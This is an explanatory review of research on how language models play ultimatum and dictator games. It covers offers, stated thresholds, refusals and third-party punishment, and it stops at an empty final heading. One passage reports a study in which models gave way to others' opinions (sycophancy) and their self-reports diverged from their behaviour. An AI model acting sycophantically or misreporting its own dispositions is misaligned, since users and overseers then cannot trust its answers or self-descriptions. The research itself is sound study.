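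In the January 2026 version, Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the generosity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which people's ratings steer a model towards being a helpful assistant. The experiment does not include a comparison with models that skipped this stage. GPT-5 mini was also trained to be a helpful assistant, but it makes the lowest offers of the six models, so this kind of training does not lead to large offers by itself. In the abstract of the revised version, Araujo and Uhlig emphasize a different explanation. They call the models' reasoning puzzling to a human observer and write that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

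### What the offers cost the proposer

The January version also reports that the models give up a large part of what they could have earned as proposers. Calculating this share requires guessing the smallest offer, *t*, that the responder would accept from a pie of *w*. The most a proposer can earn is then *w* − *t*. A proposer who offers *x* earns *w* − *x* if *x* is at least *t*, and nothing otherwise. The forgone share is the maximum minus what the proposer earns, divided by the maximum.

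For human responders, Araujo and Uhlig set the threshold *t* at 25% of the pie, so a proposer dividing 100 can earn at most 75. A proposer who offers 50 earns 50 and forgoes 25 of the possible 75, or 33%. An offer of 24 counts as refused, so the proposer forgoes 100%. For AI responders, they set *t* at the average threshold the same model stated in the same situation.

The forgone share therefore combines two opposite errors, giving away too much and offering too little. The large Llama model, playing for itself against another AI, forgoes 96% because it offers nearly everything. GPT-5 mini, advising a person who faces an AI, also forgoes 96%, although it recommends offers of only about 0.7% of the pie. Its average stated threshold is about 0.8%, so most of its offers count as refused because they are a fraction of a percentage point too low. An average is a poor cut-off here because a few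 high answers can raise it above most of the model's stated thresholds.

The mismatch is larger for DeepSeek's model. It tells a person to offer an AI 10%, but when it plays the AI in the same situation, its stated threshold is between 13% and 27%, depending on the pie. By that threshold, it would refuse the offer it recommends, and its calculated forgone share is 100%.

The fixed 25% cut-off for people is also crude, because people differ in the lowest offer they will accept. If half of all people accept 20 out of 100, a proposer who offers 20 earns 40 on average, but the calculation records zero. The exact percentages depend heavily on these assumptions, but the finding that many offers make little sense as attempts to earn money holds under any assumption about the responder, because a proposer who hands over the whole pie earns nothing. The revised abstract no longer mentions forgone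 payoffs.

### Do proposers expect a refusal?

A proposer who offers 40% may want to share, or may think the other side would refuse 20%, and the offer alone does not show which. Economists separate the two motives by having the same kind of player act as a dictator, whose gift the other side cannot refuse. If a proposer gives 10 out of 100 as a dictator and offers 35 in the ultimatum game, the first 10 reflects generosity and the other 25 is added to avoid a refusal.

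Polachek and colleagues made this comparison for ten models. They reused the instructions and pies from the experiment in the Indian villages and added a pie of 200,000 rupees, ten times the largest used there. They told each model that it owned either nothing or 493 rupees before the game, and asked each question 150 times.

| Proposer | Average offer | Offers more when the other side can refuse? |
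|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes, except with the largest pie |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| People in the Indian villages | 19% | not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

Only five of the ten models offer more when the other side can refuse. The other five offer more in the dictator game, where the other side cannot refuse, which is the opposite of what a proposer trying to avoid a refusal would do. The split does not follow the models' age. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, mostly offers more when it can be refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest in the table, offers less. The split does not follow generosity either, since the first five include both the highest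 average offer and one of the lowest.

DeepSeek-R1 shows the difference most clearly. As a dictator it nearly always gives nothing. In the ultimatum game its most common offer is a single rupee, but it often offers more, and its written reasoning considers how low it can go. In one example with a pie of 20 rupees, the reasoning states that a purely rational responder would accept 1, cites studies in which people refused low offers, and then considers 4, 5 or more. Its average offer is only 4%, but nearly all of that serves to avoid a refusal. GPT-4o offers 34%, but it gives away even more as a dictator, so the risk of refusal need not explain any of its offer.

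The lack of a gap is weak evidence by itself, because a model that gives half as a dictator has no need to raise its offer in the ultimatum game, even if it expects low offers to fail. A lower offer in the ultimatum game is stronger evidence, but the instructions may have contributed to it. They tell the proposer at some length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. Andersen's team chose that wording to draw low offers from people, which also explains why their average of 19% is so far below the usual 40%. The dictator version also recommends the minimum, but in two sentences and without the argument about the responder. A model that believes the instructions has little reason to expect refusals, and the longer argument may lower its offer more than the dictator version's short recommendation does.

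People in the villages offered a smaller share when the pie was larger. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell with every increase in the pie, and its offers were close to zero throughout. For most of the others, the share rose and fell with no clear trend. Nine of the ten models offered less after reading that they already owned 493 rupees, an effect the original experiment did not find in people.

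### Small changes in the question

Polachek and colleagues also tested how much a single sentence can change an offer. Every prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and one version repeated this instruction just before the answer. Seven of the ten models offered more when the instruction was repeated, although the repetition added no information about the game or the other player. Most of the models already offered more than the villagers had, so better imitation of the villagers would have lowered their offers. Polachek and colleagues therefore interpret the increase as sensitivity to wording.

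Stated thresholds are at least as easy to change. Wang and colleagues asked four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) for the least they would accept out of $100. All except DeepSeek-V3 named lower amounts than people do. When the researchers replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts in steps of $5, 11 of the 20 average answers (four models, five decisions each) changed significantly. GPT-4o's answer as a responder had to change, because its usual answer of $1 was not on the list.

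A persona is a description of who the model should pretend to be. Wang and colleagues tried 14 of them, varying sex, age, education, ethnicity and occupation (such as mathematician). The responder's threshold, the least money the model said it would accept, was the most sensitive of the five decisions. It shifted significantly in 52% of the comparisons, against 13% for contributions to a common pot in another game. Occupations had more effect than the other traits. No persona changed the same models' scores for economic rationality, which measure whether a series of choices is consistent.

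*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for the source of such shifts inside one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gives away 46% on average when it plays the dictator. Adding "You are a generous decision maker" to the prompt raises this to 49%, while replacing "generous" with "selfish" lowers it to 22%. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the two words and picked out the features, or recurring patterns of activity, that differed most reliably. They then removed the persona from the prompt and added that difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model was answering.

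Pushing the activity towards "generous" raised gifts in the dictator game, and pushing it towards "selfish" lowered them. In the ultimatum game, the same intervention moved the model's offers and its lowest acceptable offer in the same direction, while its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed. The shared direction is surprising if the features represent generosity, because a generous responder should accept less. It makes more sense if they represent something like a preference for equal splits, which would raise both what a player gives and what it demands. The fairness-related features promote words such as "split" and "equal", which fits that reading.

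Personas also change what proposers do, though not always as much as intended. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them divide $10. A refusal led to a new offer, for up to five rounds, so only a refusal in the last round was certain to cost the players money. Greedy proposers chose a strategy labelled greedy in 896 of 899 opening rounds, but on average they settled for 60% to 64% of the money, less than the 70% the researchers expected from a greedy person. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the models took less because they were trained to cooperate.

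Yadav and colleagues later ran a smaller test on newer models, with ten games per condition. Claude Opus 4.8 as a greedy proposer ended up with an even split against greedy and fair responders, but kept about 90% against selfless ones. They count the even splits as a failure to act greedily. But the proposer could not see the responder's persona, so it had no basis for making different opening offers to each type. It may well have asked for about 90% every time and lowered its demand only when a responder refused. If so, the model played a greedy character competently, and the even splits resulted from the responders' refusals.

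### When the money belongs to a user

In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, five of the six models stated lower thresholds when advising a person than when the money was their own. The threshold fell by 11 percentage points for DeepSeek's model, 10 for the large Llama model and 3 or less for Mistral, Gemma and GPT-5 mini. The small Llama model's threshold rose by 30 points. These changes are important for models that bargain with a user's money.

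The two versions of the question differ in wording as well as in who benefits. A model that plays for itself is asked for "the lowest share of the amount that you would accept", which is a prediction, while a model that advises a person is asked for the share "that I should accept", which is advice. An economist might well advise a friend to take any positive offer but admit to being too proud to do the same. Some of the drop could come from the change from "would" to "should".

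Thresholds for the most capable models released in 2026 are hard to find. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks for comparing models, includes a responder question, but it is also about the minimum acceptable share of $100, with no actual offer. The closest evidence comes from Gu's *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (2026), which repeated Araujo and Uhlig's design in June with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. The companies behind these consumer products replace the underlying models from time to time, so the results apply only to the versions running then.

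All five made average offers between 30% and 47%, without the extremes found in the earlier six models. They offered 4 to 25 percentage points more to a person than to an AI. Their stated thresholds fell as the amount to be split grew. All five demanded 11 to 26 points more when they acted for a person, whereas most of the earlier models demanded less. Ten repetitions of 16 situations with five products would yield 800 responses in each role, but Gu reports 6,832 offers and 8,532 thresholds, so the precision of these estimates is hard to judge.

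Gu argues that repeated rounds of training on human feedback lead models to behave as if they were human themselves. One of Gu's reasons is that models remain sensitive to people even when they serve no human user, which loyalty to a user cannot explain. A simpler explanation also fits these results: a prompt that mentions a person may make models draw more on what people have written about this game. Much of that writing describes people sharing nearly equally and refusing low offers. Across Gu's experiment and the original, the effect of acting for a person on the stated threshold ranged from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 30.

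## Do language models refuse when a low offer arrives?

Some language models reject low offers and lose money by doing so, others accept anything, and a few reject nearly everything, even half of the total. The fullest evidence comes from the SILICA benchmark. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf used it to make the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, to twelve models in both the standard game and a version where rejecting an offer earns 40 points.

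### How twelve models answered the same nine offers

A responder that only maximized points would accept every offer in the standard game and set its threshold at 40 in the version where rejecting earns points. The table groups the models by how their thresholds changed between the two versions.

| The threshold when rejecting pays 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Sits where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
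| Rises | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
| Falls | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral 7B (from 50 to 45) |
| Appears for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Stays the same | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen3-4B |
| Does not exist | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B |

Bin Tareaf does not name the three models whose threshold stayed the same, but they can be identified by elimination because he places all the others in different groups. The thresholds are approximate because the schedule skips some values. Qwen3-32B's threshold, for example, is somewhere between 30 and 33.

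R1-Distill rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. In the 40-point version, 98% of its decisions followed the payoffs, compared with a median of 61% for all the models. Apart from the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode Bin Tareaf switched off, it is also the only one of the twelve trained to reason at length before answering. Since R1-Distill also completed only part of the benchmark, he treats the link between reasoning and well-placed thresholds as exploratory.

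Another experiment makes the link more plausible. *Sparks of Rationality* had Qwen3-4B choose between a sure sum and a gamble with its reasoning mode on. The model switched sharply from one to the other at the point where the two were worth the same on average. In SILICA, with reasoning off, the same model was among those whose threshold did not change with the outside option.

Bin Tareaf describes Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as moving their thresholds only part of the way. That is a fair description if only points matter, but a responder who also dislikes inequality could move in much the same way. Suppose a rejection leaves the responder with 40 points and the proposer with nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with α for the dislike of being behind and β for the dislike of being ahead, rejecting is then worth 40 − 40β, and accepting an offer *x* is still worth *x* − α(100 − 2*x*). The two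 are level at

*x* = (40 − 40β + 100α) / (1 + 2α)

With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is 25 in the standard game and 35 in the 40-point version, close to Qwen3-14B's 25 and 33. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the thresholds are 33 and 40, the same as Qwen2.5-7B's. Two adjustable parameters can fit many pairs of numbers, so these matches don't prove that either model dislikes inequality. They do show that a threshold below the payoff-maximising one isn't necessarily an error.

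Because β is below 1, the formula predicts that a payment for rejecting always raises the lowest acceptable offer. It therefore cannot explain why this threshold fell for two models. Qwen2.5-14B rejected offers of up to about 33 when rejecting cost it money, but accepted offers of 20 or more when rejecting would have paid it 40. Mistral 7B's threshold fell less, from about half of the pie to 45.

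Among the models without a threshold, Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 when it could have had 40. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B rejected some offers, but too few and too erratically for Bin Tareaf to locate a threshold. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B rejected almost every offer in the standard game, where accepting always pays. Qwen1.5-7B offers exactly half as a proposer, so if it played against a copy of itself, the copy would almost always reject the equal split and both would get nothing.

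Only the standard game tests whether a model will give up points to refuse a bad split, so R1-Distill's excellent record in the 40-point version is no evidence that it would. At least six of the twelve models did give up points in the standard game. Four of them, Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral 7B, refused low offers and accepted better ones. The other two, Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B, refused large and small offers alike, so their refusals don't seem to be a response to unfairness.

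All twelve are small models, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results don't establish how the leading ones behave.

### Why an average rejection rate misleads

Most experiments report only how often a model rejects offers overall. The invented responders below show how little can be learned from that rate. Each faces the nine offers in Bin Tareaf's schedule once, and the points are what it would earn on average.

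| Invented responder | Offers it rejects | Points if rejecting pays 0 | Points if rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything below 40 | 67% | 135 | 375 |
| Rejects two thirds of offers at random | 67% | 97 | 337 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0 | 360 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 290 | 290 |

The top two responders have the same rejection rate, but one has a clear threshold and the other decides regardless of the offer. In the 40-point version, the responder that rejects everything earns 96% of the maximum without comparing any numbers. Bin Tareaf argues that neither this responder nor a model like Qwen3-8B responds to the situation, so rejection rates alone would not justify concluding that the first follows the payoffs or that the second has memorised a rule about accepting.

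The average also depends on which offers the model receives. Qwen3-14B always offers half, so a game between two copies of it would never show that it turns down offers of 25.

### Locating the point where a model switches

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, summarise a model's acceptance function by its switching point, the lowest offer that it accepts more than half of the time. They tested Google's Gemma-7B on pies of 2 to 10 units, split in whole numbers, and repeated each configuration 100 times. Its switching point was close to 1, the smallest possible positive offer, so it accepted almost anything above zero. When the prompt gave the model a name and a gender, the switching point rose to about 1.5, with almost no difference between "Joseph" (1.52) and "Kelly" (1.46).

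Corazzini and colleagues then use the switching point to estimate α at 0.454. They compare this with 0.6 to 1.0 for people and conclude that the model has a weak but real aversion to unfair offers. But 0.454 is too high for a responder that accepts every offer. A responder that is exactly indifferent about taking 1 unit from a pie of *w* has α = 1/(*w* − 2), which is 0.5 for a pie of 4 and 0.125 for a pie of 10. A responder that accepts 1 unit may be willing to accept even less, so the calculation gives only an upper limit on α. With the pie of 10, that limit is 0.125, and the data are compatible with an α of zero.

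*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to language models' choices in both roles and found the same difference from people. The models accepted lower offers than people tend to, so their estimated α was lower than people's, while their β was higher. The researchers first checked that each model could work out what both players would receive from a given decision, since a model that couldn't might accept an offer of 10 because of bad arithmetic.

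Gemma-7B accepted almost every positive offer, while Gemma 2 9B, from the next generation of the same family, rejected essentially every offer in SILICA. The two experiments used different prompts and different amounts to divide, so the change of model may not explain all of the difference. But a researcher who tested only one of them could have concluded that Gemma models, or language models in general, accept nearly all offers or reject nearly all of them, depending on which model they tested.

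### Earlier models, and refusals meant to pay off later

The first acceptance functions for language models date from 2022. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) described a game over $10 between two named people and compared how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject". It used 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. The largest of the five OpenAI models tested in this game produced a curve close to the human one. It almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer, much like the models without a threshold in SILICA.

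This design measures what the model expects other people to do. Changing only the names changed the answers substantially. In the largest model's simulations, men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while women accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. Aher and colleagues note that experiments with people have also found gender differences, though not uniform ones.

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had two copies of GPT-4 play five rounds against each other, dividing $100 in each round, with 400 games in all. The prompt told each copy to pretend to be a human who cares about payoffs and strategy, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Responders given "fairness concern" rejected 18% of offers from proposers given "selfishness". At first sight this is close to the 16% that people reject on average.

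The timing of the refusals suggests a different motive. GPT-4 rejected two offers in the first round and 72 in the third, and all 72 explanations from the third round mentioned the hope of better offers later. In the last round, when refusing could no longer lead to better offers, it rejected only one of 400. It was still receiving low offers at that stage. Across the final two rounds, it accepted 322 offers of $30 or less, and about 80% of its explanations mentioned how few rounds were left.

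A single-round ultimatum game is in effect a last round, and people often refuse low offers in it. GPT-4 hardly ever refused them, although its instructions to maximise payoffs and think strategically may have made refusals less likely.

Even as a way to raise later offers, the refusals look poor. When a selfish proposer faced a fair responder, the next offer rose by about $5 after a rejection and fell by about $3 after an acceptance. A refusal in round three therefore gained roughly $8 in each of the two remaining rounds, or $16 in total, which is less than the average offer of $31 in these games. A refusal in round one would have gained about $32 over the four remaining rounds, but GPT-4 almost never refused in that round. These figures are averages, and a proposer might respond more strongly to the refusal of a very low offer.

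*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern over ten rounds between 300 pairs of simulated people. The average offer fell from 40% of the pie to 27%. The rejection rate rose to 19% in round seven, then fell to about 2% by the end, when offers were lowest. Because the models refused far more often when they had more rounds to play, a rejection rate averaged over all the rounds would overstate how often they refuse when they can only lose by refusing.

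### Do models refuse what they said they would refuse?

No published study appears to have asked a model for its threshold and then, separately, made it offers below that threshold. Some models have been tested both ways in different experiments, which allows a rough comparison. Llama 3.1 8B gave a minimum when Wang and colleagues asked for one, but had no identifiable threshold when Bin Tareaf made it offers. Mistral 7B looks more consistent. Its stated thresholds averaged 47% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, and its threshold in SILICA's standard game was about half of the pie.

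Such comparisons can't show whether models act on the thresholds they state, because the threshold and decision prompts also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues' question includes an example in which the responder accepts $40, which may pull the answer towards 40. *BehaviorBench* asks for a minimum in almost the same words but without the example. The live-offer prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* uses tokens instead of dollars and states what each player receives after either answer. If a model named 30 as its minimum in one study and accepted 20 in another, the difference could be due to the wording alone.

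*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does not answer this question either. It uses a binding threshold, so the model makes no separate refusal that could be compared with what it said.

Research on other behaviour gives some idea of what to expect. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave eleven models questionnaires about what they intended to do in a specific task, then had them do it. The task came either in the same conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, or in a new one, where it could not. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour across different settings of the same model. For people, the correlation between intentions and behaviour is about 0.47.

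| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to others' opinions (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the model could no longer see its questionnaire answers. Self-reports stayed fairly stable whether or not the questionnaire and the behavioural test shared a conversation (correlation 0.59), but behaviour did not (−0.02). So answering the questionnaire had changed what the models did afterwards. A researcher who ran only the shared conversation would have concluded that the models know themselves about as well as people do.

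The correlation between self-reports and behaviour also varied widely between models. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next but did not restore the correlation with behaviour.

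It is an open question whether refusing a low offer is more like honesty or more like sycophancy in this respect. The ultimatum game is famous, so a model may have a settled habit that no questionnaire would change. But the thresholds models state shift with small changes of wording, and their refusals may shift as easily. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that inducing sadness or disgust in Qwen3-4B made it reject more unfair splits, as it does in people.

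A correlation between a model's stated thresholds and its refusals would not be enough to show that it refuses the offers it said it would. If a model always accepted offers down to 10 points below its stated threshold, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would still accept offers it had said it would refuse. In bargaining, it matters how low an offer the model will accept, as well as whether that limit rises with the stated threshold.

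Other studies have also found gaps between what models say and what they choose. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), stronger agreement with a statement about a trait sometimes went with less of the matching behaviour in concrete scenarios. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about 23 general principles and then gave them specific choices to which each principle applied. The share of answers in line with a principle shifted by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The shifts were smaller for questions about fairness, at 20 and 25 points respectively. Some of the general questions ask what people do or what models should do, so part of the gap may arise because the models were giving opinions rather than predicting their own behaviour.

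A language model's choices in one game may predict its choices in another better than standard preference tests do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated language models' preferences from 15 such tests and from three games about shared resources. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a behavioural model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. If this holds for bargaining, putting offers to a language model, even hypothetical ones, is a better first step in finding out what it will refuse than asking for the lowest offer it would accept.

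### How to test the match

A sound test would begin with two sets of fresh conversations. In one set, the researcher asks the model for the lowest offer it would accept and makes no offer. In the other, the researcher makes one offer per conversation and asks for a decision, without mentioning thresholds. Everything else stays the same, including the pie, the outside option of 0, the description of the proposer and the person who receives the money. The offers should cover a schedule like Bin Tareaf's, so that the researcher can estimate the whole acceptance function.

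The stated thresholds then give a predicted refusal rate for each offer. If 70 out of 100 answers name a minimum above 20, the model should refuse an offer of 20 about 70% of the time. Comparing actual refusals with this rate, rather than with the average threshold, avoids the common mistake of calling a model inconsistent when its behaviour merely varies from run to run.

After that, the researcher asks for the threshold and makes the offer in one conversation. The comparison needs separate conversations because a model may stay consistent with text it can see. Gu and colleagues started a new session for each prompt because they had noticed that models tend to make later answers agree with earlier ones.

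In a hypothetical example, a model states a threshold of 30 in each of 100 conversations, then receives an offer of 20, with an outside option of 0.

| Invented results for an offer of 20 | Refusals out of 100 | Average earnings per game |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh conversation | 45 | 11 |
| With its stated threshold still visible | 90 | 2 |

The model gives up 20 points each time it refuses, so these refusals count as follow-through. The rate is 45% in fresh conversations and 90% in the shared conversation. The difference is 45 percentage points, give or take about 11, which is far too large to be chance. Half of the refusals in the shared conversation would not have happened without the earlier exchange. The model accepts the offer slightly more often than not in fresh conversations, so the 90% rate does not show a firm threshold.

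Even the 45% refusal rate may have nothing to do with a threshold, because a responder that refuses 45% of all offers, whatever their size, would produce the same number. The researcher therefore also needs to measure how often the model refuses offers above its stated threshold. If it refuses an offer of 40 in 5 of 100 fresh conversations, it does respond to the size of the offer, but its acceptance rate rises gradually instead of sharply, as its stated threshold implied. If it refuses 40 just as often as 20, the stated threshold of 30 does not describe its behaviour.

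The jump from 45 to 90 could also have more than one cause. The model might be sticking to the number it gave, or the question about a minimum might have primed it to respond to fairness before the offer arrived. A researcher could separate these explanations by replacing the model's answer in the transcript with a different one, such as 10. If the model now accepts 20, it is following the number in the transcript. If it still refuses, the question itself probably made the difference.

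A threshold test should also ask for one labelled number and one labelled decision, because a program can misread decisions in free-form reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a study of poker by Wang (2026), a simple program searched the models' written reasoning for their decisions, and what it found differed from their actual moves in 22% to 26% of cases. Most of these mismatches were the program's errors, because the models mention several possible moves before choosing one. When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, the mismatch fell to between 0.7% and 1.8%.

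The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose between cooperating and defecting, Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. If "Accept" is always listed first, as in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, a model that tends to pick the first option would seem willing to accept any offer. Alternating the order would reveal this bias.

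The poker study also suggests which way models might depart from their thresholds. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 estimate its chance of winning, restate a rule for when to raise the bet, and then decide. It broke the rule it had just stated in about one decision in nine, and 99.5% of these departures were towards the more cautious move. In a follow-up test, the rate halved when the model was told to apply the rule mechanically. A stated threshold is a similar rule, and accepting a low offer is the cautious way to break it. If the pattern carries over to bargaining, a model that says it will refuse anything below 30 will more often accept 20 than refuse 40.

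## Do models refuse out of fairness, spite or a remembered pattern?

Four of the models in Bin Tareaf's experiment gave up points to refuse low offers and accepted better ones, as people do. The models may be responding to unfairness, trying to make the proposer worse off, or repeating what their training text says about people in this famous game. All three can produce the same refusals in the standard ultimatum game, so researchers have to change the game to tell which explanation is right.

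### What each explanation predicts

Fairness covers two motives. A responder who dislikes unequal outcomes, as Fehr and Schmidt describe, considers only what each player gets. One who punishes unfair conduct also considers what else the proposer could have offered, as many people did in Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment.

Spite is a willingness to pay to lower another player's payoff, even if the other player has done nothing wrong and the outcome becomes no more equal. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a simple formula for it, in which a player subtracts a fraction of the other player's payoff from their own. If *s* is that fraction, a player who gets *x* while the other gets *y* has utility

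*u* = *x* − *s* · *y*

With *s* = 0.5, accepting 33 out of 100 is worth 33 − 33.5 = −0.5, and accepting 34 is worth 34 − 33 = 1. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. This responder therefore refuses 33 and accepts 34, as does an inequality-averse responder with α = 1.

Spiteful and inequality-averse responders behave differently if they have an outside option of 40 and a refusal still leaves the proposer with nothing. The spiteful responder now holds out for 60, because any lower offer is worth less than 40 to them. The inequality-averse responder always accepts an even split, because it is worth 50 to them and the outside option is worth at most 40.

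A responder that follows a remembered pattern refuses the offers people typically refuse in published experiments, roughly those below a third of the total.

| Change to the game | Dislike of unequal outcomes | Punishing unfair conduct | Spite | Remembered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing becomes more expensive | fewer refusals | fewer refusals | fewer refusals | little change |
| The split becomes more unequal | more refusals | more refusals | more refusals | a jump at the familiar threshold |
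| The proposer had no fairer option | no change | fewer refusals | no change | little change |
| The outside option rises to 40 | higher threshold, but below half | higher threshold | higher threshold, often above half | little change |
| The split is equal and destroying it is cheap | no refusals | no refusals | refusals | no refusals |

The predictions in the last column are the least certain because published texts also describe how people react to high stakes or to a proposer who had no choice, and a model could reproduce those findings from memory. Memory is easiest to detect when a rule change makes the famous answer wrong. Bin Tareaf's 40-point version changes the rules in this way, and Qwen3-32B still accepted offers of about a third of the pie or more.

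### Paying to punish someone else's unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on these questions, uses a different game. It compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults over 796,100 decisions. In each round, two players have earned 30 points together. One proposes a split, which the other has to accept. A third player, the observer, has 10 points and can spend points to wipe out the proposer's share. The recipient keeps their share either way.

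The people and the models all played the observer. They saw six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10, each at ten punishment costs, from 0 to 9 points. Each of the 60 rounds had a new pair of players, so punishing could not benefit the observer later. A point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants, so even the most expensive punishment cost them only about one US cent.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model simulated 1,017 agents, each prompted with the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real participant. People and agents rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, once after seeing the split and again after deciding.

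All four models punished more often than people did. Compared with people, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person would punish half of the time, a model with 12 times the odds would punish 92% of the time.

People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment rate instead jumped between an equal split (15:15) and a two-point difference (16:14), then stayed high and roughly level up to a ten-point difference (20:10).

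| Observer | Correlation between unpleasant feelings and punishing | Effect of a higher cost on punishing | Distance from the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | −0.23 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | −0.18 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | +0.14 | 19.0 |

The third column comes from a statistical analysis of what predicts each decision, and a negative number means a higher cost discourages punishment. Cost discouraged people more than it discouraged any model, although people had only a cent at stake. The reasoning models came closer to people than the other two models, both in their response to cost and in the overall balance between cost and emotion (last column). GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive, which none of the explanations predicts.

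A dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't easily explain the reaction to 16:14, because punishing that split leaves the proposer with 0 and the recipient with 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14. A rule against unfair conduct explains it better. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models apply a learned rule, "punish unfairness", with little adjustment for the details, and that they are more rigid because they have nothing real at stake.

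If the models rely on memory, they may have learned only the summary in textbooks and articles that people punish unfairness. That summary gives no basis for punishing a 16:14 split less than a 20:10 split. The models aren't reproducing the human data, because people's punishment rises gradually as splits become more unequal.

Liu and colleagues argue that something like emotion drives the models' decisions. To test this, they left out the questions about feelings in some runs. People and models both punished more when they had to report their feelings, and the increase was larger for GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than for people. People also punished more after reporting their feelings than after solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid, so having an extra task does not explain the effect in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between emotion and punishment is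 not merely inherited from patterns in the training text.

The experiment shows that asking about feelings increases punishment, but it doesn't show that the models have an emotional state that causes it. The question suggests that feelings matter to the decision, and the model's rating stays in the conversation while it decides. In text written by people, someone who reports strong outrage usually acts on it, so a model that continues such text in the usual way would also punish more.

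Cost also changes the role of emotion differently in the models than in people. Between low and high costs, the part of the punishment explained by unpleasant feelings shrank by almost half in people but tripled in o3-mini. The reasoning models' choices followed their reported feelings more closely as the cost rose, whereas one would expect a person to hesitate more before acting on anger.

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same task to five models and 54 people. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished unfair splits but not fair ones, and their average punishment rates were close to people's. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at a high rate and largely ignored the cost. Llama 3 8B punished often but distinguished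 less between fair and unfair splits, while Qwen2.5 7B rarely punished at all. Harsh punishment of unfairness is therefore common, but not universal, among the models in these two studies.

### Why an observer's punishment differs from a refusal

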